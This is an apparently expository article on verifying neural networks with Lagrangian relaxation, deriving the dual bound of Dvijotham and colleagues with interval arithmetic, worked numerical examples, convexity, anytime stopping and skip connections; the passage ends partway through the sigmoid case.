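# Verifying neural networks with Lagrangian relaxation: bounds that hold whenever the computation stops

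## Background: verification as a search for the worst violation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing measures how often the network is right on a sample of inputs. The standard example comes from image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice, called an adversarial perturbation, can alter the label that a network assigns. The property to prove is that no perturbation below a certain size alters the label. Other properties concern physical systems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

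Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, treated verification as a search for the input that violates the property most. They used Lagrangian relaxation, a technique from operations research, to compute an upper bound on the size of the violation without finding that input. If the bound is below zero, no violation exists.

### Networks and properties

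A feedforward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $b$, and then applies a fixed function $h$, the activation function, to every component of the result. Write $x^0$ for the input and number the layers from 0:

$$z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \qquad x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1.$$

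A component of $z^l$ is a neuron's pre-activation, and the matching component of $x^{l+1}$ is its activation. The vector $x^L$ is the network's output. The most common activation function is the ReLU, $h(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped alternatives. In the last layer, $h$ is often the identity.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, $r$ and $t$, three ReLU neurons and one output, with all biases zero. The pre-activations are $r - t$, $t$ and $-t$, and the output adds the first two activations and subtracts the third:

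$$y = \max(r-t, 0) + \max(t, 0) - \max(-t, 0).$$

The last two terms always add up to $t$, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. For $r = 3$ and $t = 2$, the pre-activations are 1, 2 and −2, the activations are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3.

A property, in the form Dvijotham and colleagues use, requires a linear function of the output to stay at or below zero over an input set $\mathcal{S}$:

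$$c^\top x^L + d \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x^0 \in \mathcal{S}.$$

An image classifier produces one score per label and assigns the label with the highest score. To prove that no perturbation changes the true label $i$ to label $j$, we set $d = 0$ and let $c$ have 1 in position $j$, −1 in position $i$, and zeros elsewhere. The expression is then the score of label $j$ minus the score of label $i$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon$. For a classifier with ten labels, full robustness around one image requires nine such proofs, one for each wrong label.

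### The worst violation, and why a bound is enough

The worst violation is the largest value that the expression reaches anywhere in the input set:

$$p^\star = \max \; c^\top x^L + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \;\; x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l), \;\; x^0 \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The maximisation is over the values of all the neurons as well as the input, even though the input determines those values. Writing the problem this way expresses the network as a list of equations, which a relaxation can loosen.

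The property holds exactly when $p^\star \le 0$, but proving it doesn't require computing $p^\star$. An upper bound $U \ge p^\star$ is enough if $U$ is negative, because every input in the set then gives a value of at most $p^\star \le U < 0$. If $U$ is positive, the property may or may not hold, because $p^\star$ could be on either side of zero.

If both inputs to Bollig's network range over $[0, 1]$ and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5, then $c = 1$ and $d = -1.5$. The network outputs the larger input, which is at most 1, so $p^\star = -0.5$. An upper bound of −0.2 would prove the property, while an upper bound of 0.5 would also be correct but too loose to prove it.

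### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero. When linear inequalities describe the input set, fixing the side on which each ReLU's pre-activation lies turns the maximisation into a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But Katz and colleagues point out that with $n$ ReLUs, a solver that splits cases naively faces $2^n$ subproblems in the worst case. Their aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

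Complexity theory gives little hope of an algorithm that verifies every network quickly. Katz and colleagues stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. Their proof relied on guessing a violating input and running the network on it, but didn't show that, whenever a violation exists, some violating input is short enough to write down. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) supplied the missing argument, repaired the proof of NP-hardness, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. These results concern finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows to be coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete, for ReLU networks only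 four neurons wide. Smooth activations don't remove the difficulty, since Dvijotham and colleagues note that the maximisation is already NP-hard for one hidden layer of sigmoids.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, any fast method for computing upper bounds will be badly loose on some networks. How loose it is on the networks people actually train has to be measured.

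### What a failed attack leaves open

Attacking the network is a way to look for violations that takes little computation. An attack starts from the original image and adjusts the pixels, usually by following the gradient of the score difference, until the label changes or the search stops. Any input that the attack tries gives a lower bound on $p^\star$. If that bound is positive, the property is false and the input is a counterexample. A negative bound shows only that this search, from this starting point, found no violation. Exhaustive search is infeasible because a digit image of 784 pixels, each free to move by up to two grey levels up or down, has up to $5^{784}$ neighbours, around $10^{548}$.

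People who took failed attacks as evidence of robustness have often been wrong. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used attacks based on gradient-free optimisation to cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be incorrect.

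Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the same point in *SoundnessBench* by building examples. They trained networks both to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else, then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, and in each case the property is false but the attacks find no violation.

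### Sound, complete, incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that are all sound in theory, but only some are complete. The incomplete methods compute a conservative approximation, so they sometimes have to return "unknown".

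An upper bound on $p^\star$ gives this kind of incomplete verifier. If the bound is negative, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier has no answer, even if the property is true. The field regards having no answer as a much smaller failing than giving a wrong one. In the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A method that is sound on paper can also give wrong answers if its code has bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in three well-established verifiers.

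### Interval arithmetic

The simplest upper bound comes from tracking, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. Write $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ for the lower and upper limits on $x$, and split the weight matrix into its positive entries $[W]_+$ and its negative entries $[W]_-$, with zeros in the remaining places. To make a weighted sum as large as possible, take the upper limit wherever the weight is positive and the lower limit wherever it is negative; to make it small, do the reverse:

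$$\overline{z}^l = [W^l]_+ \overline{x}^l + [W^l]_- \underline{x}^l + b^l, \qquad \underline{z}^l = [W^l]_+ \underline{x}^l + [W^l]_- \overline{x}^l + b^l,$$

$$\overline{x}^{l+1} = h^l(\overline{z}^l), \qquad \underline{x}^{l+1} = h^l(\underline{z}^l).$$

(Dvijotham and colleagues misprint $\underline{x}^l$ as $\underline{z}^l$ in their formula for the upper limit.) The second line assumes that $h$ never decreases, which is true of the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. For an activation function that sometimes decreases, the second line must use the function's minimum and maximum over the range instead. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

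On Bollig's network with both inputs in $[0,1]$, the pre-activations $r-t$, $t$ and $-t$ get the ranges $[-1,1]$, $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$. The ReLU turns these into $[0,1]$, $[0,1]$ and $[0,0]$, and the output gets the range $[0,2]$, while its true range is $[0,1]$. The property that the output never exceeds 1.5 is therefore true, but the bound on its worst violation is $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the proof fails.

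The error arises because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same $t$. The first neuron reaches 1 only when $t = 0$ and the second only when $t = 1$, but the bound is computed as if both could reach 1 at once. In a deep network, every layer starts from ranges that earlier layers have already inflated, so the excess tends to grow. These ranges are still useful because the Lagrangian method needs a valid range for every neuron before it can start, and interval arithmetic provides one with very little computation.

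### Lagrangian relaxation on two variables

Lagrangian relaxation recovers some of the dependence that interval arithmetic discards. It applies to optimisation problems that would be easy without certain constraints. It removes those constraints and adds a term to the objective that penalises violating them. The weight on each violation is called a multiplier.

Consider this problem:

$$\max \; u^2 - v^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u = v, \quad 0 \le u \le 2, \quad 0 \le v \le 2.$$

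The answer is obviously 0, which makes it a convenient test. Suppose that the constraint $u = v$ were the hard part. Dropping it outright allows $u = 2$ and $v = 0$, for a value of 4. That is a valid upper bound and a poor one. Now add the term $\lambda(u - v)$ for some number $\lambda$ of either sign. The problem falls into two pieces with one variable each:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{0 \le u \le 2} \left(u^2 + \lambda u\right) + \max_{0 \le v \le 2} \left(-v^2 - \lambda v\right).$$

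| $\lambda$ | $u$ piece | $v$ piece | upper bound $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Every entry in the last column is a correct upper bound on the true answer, because the added term is zero whenever $u = v$, but some bounds are tighter than others. For example, $\lambda = -2$ gives a bound tight enough to prove that $u^2 - v^2$ never exceeds 1.5 under the constraint, while $\lambda = -1$ does not. Searching for a good multiplier can therefore improve the bound but can never make it wrong, so the search can stop at any time.

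The best value here is 1, at $\lambda = -2$, and the difference between it and the true maximum of 0 is the relaxation gap. At $\lambda = -2$ the $u$ piece attains its maximum at 0 and at 2, while the $v$ piece attains its maximum at 1, so no pair of maximizers satisfies $u = v$. In a network, the layer equations replace $u = v$, and each equation has its own multiplier.

Lagrangian relaxation is much older than deep learning. In *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems*, Fisher (1981) describes the observation behind it, that many hard problems are easy problems complicated by a relatively small set of side constraints. The early uses Fisher lists include Lorie and Savage's work on capital budgeting in 1955 and Hugh Everett's generalised multipliers in 1963. The method in its present form dates from 1970, when Held and Karp applied it to the travelling salesman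 problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They relaxed this into an easy problem about minimum spanning trees. Arthur Geoffrion gave the technique its name in 1974. Most problems in that literature are minimisations, so the bounds are lower bounds. Changing the sign turns them into the upper bounds used for verification.

Neural networks fit Fisher's description only loosely, because Dvijotham and colleagues relax all the equations that define the network, not a small set of side constraints. The remaining problem is very easy, but the quality of the bound depends heavily on the multipliers.

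### The 2018 paper among its contemporaries

When Dvijotham and colleagues published their method, there were two main types of complete verifier. One type adapted SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex, the best-known example, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It lets variables violate the ReLU equations temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repair fails. Katz and colleagues used it on networks an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. Until then, dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The other type used mixed-integer programming, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that indicates whether it is active. Both types depended heavily on the network being piecewise linear, and neither scaled well to large networks.

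The incomplete methods of the time replaced the maximisation with an easier convex problem. Rüdiger Ehlers published a linear-programming relaxation for ReLU networks in 2017. Kolter and Wong derived a dual of it to train networks that would be easy to verify. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied semidefinite programming, which is related to linear programming but takes more computation, to networks with one hidden layer.

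Dvijotham and colleagues belong to this second group, and their method is also sound but incomplete. It covers more cases than the others, since its bound applies to feedforward networks with any activation function and to some discrete input sets as well as continuous ones. For ReLU networks, the best value of the bound equals that of Ehlers's linear program. Dvijotham and colleagues minimise a convex function over all real values of the multipliers. Kolter and Wong's dual had constraints, and eliminating them made the problem nonconvex. The paper by Dvijotham and colleagues won the best paper award at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, according to its short version, *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019).

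Complete verifiers have since adopted similar fast incomplete bounds. α,β-CROWN, the winner among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, computes linear bounds on graphics processors and tightens them by gradient steps. When a bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

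## Building the bound from the network's layers

The two-variable problem had one awkward constraint and needed one multiplier. A network has an equation for every pre-activation and another for every activation, and Dvijotham and colleagues attach a multiplier to each. The resulting bound is a sum of small maximisations, each simple enough to do by hand in a small network.

### Relaxing the equations

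The vector $\mu^l$ holds one multiplier for each equation in $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$, and $\lambda^l$ holds one for each equation in $x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l)$. The last activation equation needs no multiplier, because $h^{L-1}(z^{L-1})$ can take the place of $x^L$ in the objective. Adding the weighted violations to the objective gives a function known as the Lagrangian:

$$J(x, z; \mu, \lambda) = c^\top h^{L-1}(z^{L-1}) + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} (\lambda^l)^\top \bigl(x^{l+1} - h^l(z^l)\bigr) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (\mu^l)^\top \bigl(z^l - W^l x^l - b^l\bigr).$$

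For a fixed choice of multipliers, the inner problem is to maximise $J$ over all the neuron values at once. The equations no longer restrict these values, so a pre-activation may differ from the weighted sum that defines it. Only two kinds of hard limit remain. The input $x^0$ must lie in the input set $\mathcal{S}$, and every other neuron value must lie in its neuron range. The maximum, as a function of the multipliers, is the dual function:

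$$g(\mu, \lambda) = \max_{x,\,z} \; J(x, z; \mu, \lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^0 \in \mathcal{S}, \;\; \underline{x}^l \le x^l \le \overline{x}^l, \;\; \underline{z}^l \le z^l \le \overline{z}^l.$$

"Penalty" is a slightly loose word for the added terms, because a multiplier can discourage violations in only one direction and encourages them in the other. For example, with a multiplier of −0.5 on a linear-layer equation, $J$ falls by 0.5 for each unit by which the pre-activation exceeds its weighted sum and rises by 0.5 for each unit by which it falls short.

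The construction works only because the problem treats the neuron values as separate variables. If we had written the network as a single function of its input, there would be no layer equations to relax, and the dual function would be a constant equal to $p^\star$, the number we can't compute. *Convex Optimization* notes that the dual of any unconstrained problem is a constant and "quite useless", but that introducing new variables and equations can produce a useful one.

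### Why every choice of multipliers gives a bound

Run the network on any input in $\mathcal{S}$, and let $x$ and $z$ be the values it computes. Then

$$c^\top x^L + d \;=\; J(x, z; \mu, \lambda) \;\le\; g(\mu, \lambda).$$

The equality holds because a true run satisfies every layer equation, so every penalty is zero. The inequality holds because a true run stays within the hard limits and is therefore one of the candidates the inner problem maximises over.

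Applying this to the input with the worst violation gives $p^\star \le g(\mu, \lambda)$. This result, known in optimisation as weak duality, is the first half of Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper. The proof holds however the multipliers were chosen and whatever the shape of the activation functions, provided the neuron ranges are correct. If a true run could leave one of the ranges, the inner problem might exclude that run, and $g$ could then be too small.

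### One piece per layer and one per neuron

The inner problem has a variable for every input, pre-activation and hidden activation, but it separates into independent problems when we group its terms by variable.

Take the activations $x^l$ of a hidden layer. They appear in $J$ twice, once in the equation that defines them, with multipliers $\lambda^{l-1}$, and once in the linear layer that they feed, with multipliers $\mu^l$. Both appearances are linear, and the combined coefficients are

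$$a^l = \lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l.$$

Each activation can take any value in its range, so the best choice follows the same rule as in interval arithmetic, with these coefficients in place of the weights. An activation with range $[0, 2]$ and coefficient 3 therefore contributes 6 to the bound, while one with the same range and coefficient −3 contributes 0. Splitting $a^l$ into its positive and negative entries, and including the bias term, we get the closed form for the whole layer:

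$$f_l(\lambda^{l-1}, \mu^l) = [a^l]_+^\top \, \overline{x}^l + [a^l]_-^\top \, \underline{x}^l - (b^l)^\top \mu^l, \qquad l = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The input has no activation equation before it, so its coefficients are just $-(W^0)^\top \mu^0$, and its piece is

$$f_0(\mu^0) = \max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}} \; -\left((W^0)^\top \mu^0\right)^\top x^0 - (b^0)^\top \mu^0.$$

When each input has its own lower and upper limit, the closed form for hidden layers works here too. Other input sets need a different calculation, but the function to maximise is always linear.

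That leaves the pre-activations. Component $k$ of $z^l$ appears in its own linear-layer equation and inside the activation function, so its piece is a maximisation over one number:

$$\tilde f_{l,k}(\lambda^l_k, \mu^l_k) = \max_{\underline{z}^l_k \le z \le \overline{z}^l_k} \; \mu^l_k \, z - \lambda^l_k \, h^l_k(z).$$

The formula still holds in the last layer, where the activation term comes from the objective, if we set $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$. For a ReLU, the function has two straight segments, so its maximum is at an end of the range or at zero. Sigmoids and other activation functions need a little more work.

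Adding up the pieces gives the full dual function:

$$g(\mu, \lambda) = d + f_0(\mu^0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} f_l(\lambda^{l-1}, \mu^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \sum_k \tilde f_{l,k}(\lambda^l_k, \mu^l_k).$$

Splitting the problem does not loosen the bound. No hard constraint links variables in different pieces, so the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. All the looseness comes from the earlier step, which replaced the equations with penalties.

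The number of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of neurons. A classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each and ten outputs has 410 pre-activations and 400 hidden activations, so it has 810 multipliers. Evaluating $g$ takes one multiplication by a transposed weight matrix per layer, plus a one-dimensional maximisation for each pre-activation. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, used a closely related dual and observed that its linear operations resemble those of a forward or backward pass. Their implementation could therefore use the same graphics processors and software as training, and it computed several hundred bounds at once on one processor.

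### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2, 0).$$

The pre-activations are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and interval arithmetic gives both the range $[-2, 2]$. The largest possible output is 2. If both pre-activations are positive, the output is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the output equals that pre-activation, which is also at most 2.

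We want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 3.2. Because $y$ is the sum of the two activations, we can treat the activations as the network's output vector and set $c = (1, 1)$ and $d = -3.2$. The network then has one layer, and since the last activation equation needs no multiplier, only $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ remain.

The piece for neuron $i$ is the maximum of $\mu_i z + \max(z, 0)$ over the range $[-2, 2]$. The candidates $z = -2$, $z = 0$ and $z = 2$ give the values $-2\mu_i$, 0 and $2 + 2\mu_i$. In the input piece, $x_1$ has the coefficient $-(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$ and $x_2$ has the coefficient $-(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. Each input can go to whichever end of $[-1, 1]$ makes its term positive, so the piece is a sum of absolute values. Leaving out the constant $d$ for the moment, the upper bound on $y$ is

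$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} \max(-2\mu_i,\; 0,\; 2 + 2\mu_i) \;+\; |\mu_1 + \mu_2| + |\mu_1 - \mu_2|.$$

| $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ | piece for each neuron | input piece | upper bound on $y$ | bound on the violation of $y \le 3.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

All four bounds on the violation are correct, but only $\mu = (-0.5, -0.5)$ gives a bound below zero, which proves the property.

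The first row is the interval bound. With both multipliers at zero, the solution to the inner problem sets both pre-activations to 2, regardless of the inputs. No real input produces both values, since $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. Making the multipliers negative penalises pre-activations larger than the inputs can produce. From 0 to −0.5, the two neuron pieces together shrink twice as fast as the input piece grows, so the bound falls. Beyond −0.5, the neuron pieces are largest at $z = -2$, where the negative multipliers increase the objective, so the bound rises steeply.

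Reducing the bound requires lowering both multipliers together. The input piece equals twice the larger of $|\mu_1|$ and $|\mu_2|$, so lowering only $\mu_1$ to −0.5 adds as much to the input piece as it removes from the neuron piece, and the bound stays at 4. Lowering $\mu_2$ as well adds nothing more to the input piece, and the bound drops to 3. No multipliers bring it below 3 with these neuron ranges, which follows from the comparison with linear programming. This bound therefore can't prove that $y$ never exceeds 2.5, even though that is true.

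In any network, setting all the multipliers to zero gives the bound that follows from the neuron ranges alone. *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* describes interval arithmetic as this special case. A search that starts from zero multipliers and keeps its best result therefore cannot return a worse bound than interval arithmetic.

### What the neuron ranges contribute

The example also shows why the ranges have to stay as hard limits. Without them, the neuron piece $\mu_i z + \max(z, 0)$ would grow forever as $z$ fell unless $\mu_i \ge 0$, and as $z$ rose unless $\mu_i \le -1$. No number satisfies both conditions, so every choice of multipliers would give an infinite bound. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in a related dual, where nonzero multipliers are unlikely to give a finite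 bound without limits on the hidden layers, because only the input's piece contains any information about the input set.

The ranges don't have to be tight. If we widen them from $[-2, 2]$ to $[-3, 3]$ in the example, the multipliers $(-0.5, -0.5)$ give an upper bound of 4 instead of 3, which is looser but still correct. But ranges that are too narrow can make the bound wrong. With the false range $[-0.5, 0.5]$ for both neurons, zero multipliers would give an upper bound of 1, although the network can output 2.

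Jordan and colleagues point out that the separate intervals can be replaced by any set that contains every value the layer can take on inputs from $\mathcal{S}$. They used zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a box, because a zonotope can record that two neurons depend on the same input. However, the maximisation over a layer then no longer splits into a separate problem for each neuron. Jordan and colleagues proved that maximising a layer's piece over a zonotope is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard, so they had to relax these pieces again. One of their solutions is to split each layer into pairs of neurons, for which the exact maximum is still quick to find. Intervals keep the original method simple because each neuron's piece depends on only one number.

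### No sign or feasibility conditions

Many applications of Lagrangian relaxation restrict the signs of the multipliers. A multiplier for an inequality must have a particular sign because the added term is nonzero at points that satisfy the inequality strictly. For example, suppose we want the maximum of $-u$ subject to $u \le 1$, with $u$ between 0 and 2. The maximum is 0, at $u = 0$. Adding the term $\lambda(1 - u)$ with $\lambda = -1$ turns the objective into $-u - (1 - u)$, which is −1 for every $u$ and so doesn't give an upper bound on 0. With $\lambda \ge 0$, the added term never lowers the objective at allowed points, so the bound is valid.

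The layer equations don't have this problem. A true run satisfies each equation exactly, so the penalty is zero whatever the sign of the multiplier. The duals of linear-programming relaxations have both nonnegative multipliers and free ones, which can take any sign. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces each activation equation with two inequalities, which confine the activation between a lower and an upper curve. The multipliers for these inequalities must be nonnegative, while those for the linear-layer equations are free. The dual in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) has the same division.

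A second kind of restriction on the multipliers arises when variables have no limits. In the standard linear program that Boyd and colleagues use as an example, the dual function is finite only if the multipliers satisfy a system of equations. Multipliers that violate the system even slightly give an infinite bound, which is useless. In the neural network dual, every variable lies in a bounded set, so $g$ is finite for all real multipliers, and an algorithm can change them without checking that they satisfy any equations.

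*A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* uses this freedom in a training method. A second neural network takes the first one's activations as input and outputs a set of multipliers. The method doesn't require the second network to satisfy exact constraints or find the exact minimum, which its approximate predictions couldn't be relied on to do. A bad prediction loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

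### Why the dual function is convex

The second half of Theorem 1 is that $g$ is a convex function of the multipliers. This means that between any two choices of multipliers, $g$ never rises above the straight line joining its values at those two choices. In the example, $g$ without the constant is 4 at $(0,0)$ and 6 at $(-1,-1)$. Halfway between them it is 3, which is below the average of 5.

The dual function is convex even though the network is not, because the multipliers enter $J$ only as weights. When all the neuron values are fixed, quantities such as $W^l x^l$ and $h^l(z^l)$ are plain numbers, so $J$ is a linear function of the multipliers plus a constant. The dual function is the maximum of these functions over all possible sets of neuron values, and the maximum of any collection of such functions is convex. In the example, the three candidates for a neuron's pre-activation give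 three straight lines, $-2\mu_i$, 0 and $2 + 2\mu_i$, and the neuron's piece equals the highest of them at each value of $\mu_i$. Davenport (2021) calls the corresponding result for minimisation problems, where the dual function is concave, "a remarkable fact", since it holds whether or not the original problem is convex.

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a descent method can't get stuck at a worse one. But convexity doesn't guarantee that $g$ is easy to evaluate. The dual of Jordan and colleagues stays convex when zonotopes replace intervals, even though computing a single exact value then requires solving NP-hard problems. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues is practical because its dual function is convex and its inner problem splits into trivial subproblems.

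### Stopping at any time

A search for better multipliers produces a sequence of bounds. If it visits the four rows of the table in order, the bounds on $y$ are 4, 3.5, 3 and 6, so the last step loosens the bound. All four are valid, so the search can report the smallest, 3. A program therefore needs to store only the best bound so far and the multipliers that produced it. It can stop when time runs out or as soon as the bound on the violation becomes negative, which happens at the third step for the property $y \le 3.2$ and at the second for the easier property $y \le 3.7$.

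Dvijotham and colleagues call the method anytime for this reason. Computer scientists use the word for any algorithm that returns a usable answer when interrupted, usually an approximation that improves with more time. The guarantee here is stronger, because an early answer may be loose but is never below $p^\star$. If a solver instead approaches the maximum of a relaxed problem from below, by moving through feasible points, its current value may be smaller than $p^\star$, so stopping it early doesn't guarantee a valid bound.

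Statisticians use a similar phrase, *anytime-valid* inference, for a different guarantee: the inference stays valid even if a researcher looks at the results along the way and decides when to stop collecting data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes a sample size chosen in advance, and looking repeatedly gives it more chances to be wrong. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

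The statistical remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to allow for the extra looks. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it as a series in which the probability that all the intervals contain the unknown quantity is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. With $\alpha = 0.05$, up to one experiment in twenty may produce at least one interval that misses the quantity.

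The dual bound has no $\alpha$, because it involves no random sample. It follows from the weights, the input set and the neuron ranges, so it can't be wrong, apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Choosing the smallest of a million dual bounds adds no risk, since they are all valid. Some other methods for neural networks give statistical guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues mention. It certifies robustness with high probability, which leaves a small chance of error.

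### Convolutions and skip connections

Most networks for images contain convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights at every position of an image. Each output is still a weighted sum of inputs plus a bias, so the layer fits $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$ with a matrix that has many repeated entries and even more zeros. For a layer that maps 16 channels of 32 by 32 pixels to another 16 channels of the same size, this matrix would have about 268 million entries, while a convolution with a 3 by 3 grid has only 2,304 distinct weights. The matrix never has to be written down, because the dual function uses only the product $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$, which deep learning software computes directly from the small grid, as it does when it propagates gradients backwards. De Palma and colleagues count this as an advantage over standard linear-programming solvers, which often have to treat a convolution as a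 general matrix.

Skip connections carry a layer's activations past the next layer and add them in further along. They are the defining feature of residual networks. Dvijotham and colleagues stated that their method applies to general feedforward architectures but derived it for plain layers, and Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, listed it among the methods that handle only networks without skip connections. The extension takes one extra term. Suppose that layer $m$ also receives the activations of an earlier hidden layer $k$ through a matrix $V$:

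$$z^m = W^m x^m + V x^k + b^m.$$

The equation keeps its multipliers $\mu^m$, and a true run still makes the penalty zero, so the proof of soundness doesn't change. The only difference is that $x^k$ now appears in one more penalty. Its coefficients become

$$a^k = \lambda^{k-1} - (W^k)^\top \mu^k - V^\top \mu^m,$$

and the closed form for the layer works as before. If the connection simply copies the activations, $V$ is the identity matrix and the extra term is $-\mu^m$. In the network, the skip connection carries activations forward from layer $k$ to layer $m$, whereas in the dual it carries multipliers back from layer $m$ to layer $k$. Wong and colleagues found the same reversal in their own dual, which they built from a separate module for each operation so that software could assemble the bound for any architecture automatically. The neuron ranges need a matching correction, since interval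 arithmetic for $z^m$ must include the range of $V x^k$ as well as that of $W^m x^m$.

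## Solving the inner problem for each activation function

Most of the dual function is matrix arithmetic. The exception is the piece for each pre-activation, because it contains the activation function. Without the layer and neuron indices, the task is

$$\max_{\underline z \le z \le \overline z} \varphi(z), \qquad \varphi(z) = \mu z - \lambda h(z).$$

For most common activation functions, a program can solve the inner problem exactly by evaluating $\varphi$ at a short list of points and taking the largest value. When $\varphi$ is continuous, its maximum over a closed range is at an end of the range, at a kink, or at a stationary point, where the derivative $\mu - \lambda h'(z)$ is zero. The list must include all such points.

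Extra candidates are harmless as long as they lie in the range, because the value of $\varphi$ at any point there is at most the maximum. Leaving out a candidate can make the computed maximum too low. The total $g$ may then fall below $p^\star$, and the verifier can certify a false property.

### ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions

With a ReLU, $\varphi$ has slope $\mu$ below zero and slope $\mu - \lambda$ above it. If the range contains zero, the maximum is

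$$\max\bigl(\mu \underline z,\; 0,\; (\mu - \lambda)\,\overline z\bigr).$$

If the whole range lies on one side of zero, $\varphi$ is a straight line there and only the two ends need checking. For $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ on $[-2, 3]$, the candidates −2, 0 and 3 give −1, 0 and −1.5, so the maximum is 0, at the kink, whereas checking only the ends would give −1.

Any continuous piecewise-linear function works the same way, with one candidate for each kink. For a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$, $\varphi$ approaches 0 from one side of the jump and $-\lambda$ from the other. The program has to include both values, even though $\varphi$ takes only one of them at $z = 0$.

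### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ has derivative $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, so a stationary point satisfies

$$\sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)) = \mu/\lambda.$$

This is a quadratic equation in $\sigma(z)$, with solutions $\sigma(z) = (1 \pm q)/2$, where $q = \sqrt{1 - 4\mu/\lambda}$. To recover $z$, apply the inverse of the sigmoid, called the logit, $\sigma^{-1}(s) = \ln(s/(1-s))$:

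$$z_\pm = \pm \ln \frac{1+q}{1-q}, \qquad \text{provided } 0 < \mu/\lambda \le \tfrac14.$$

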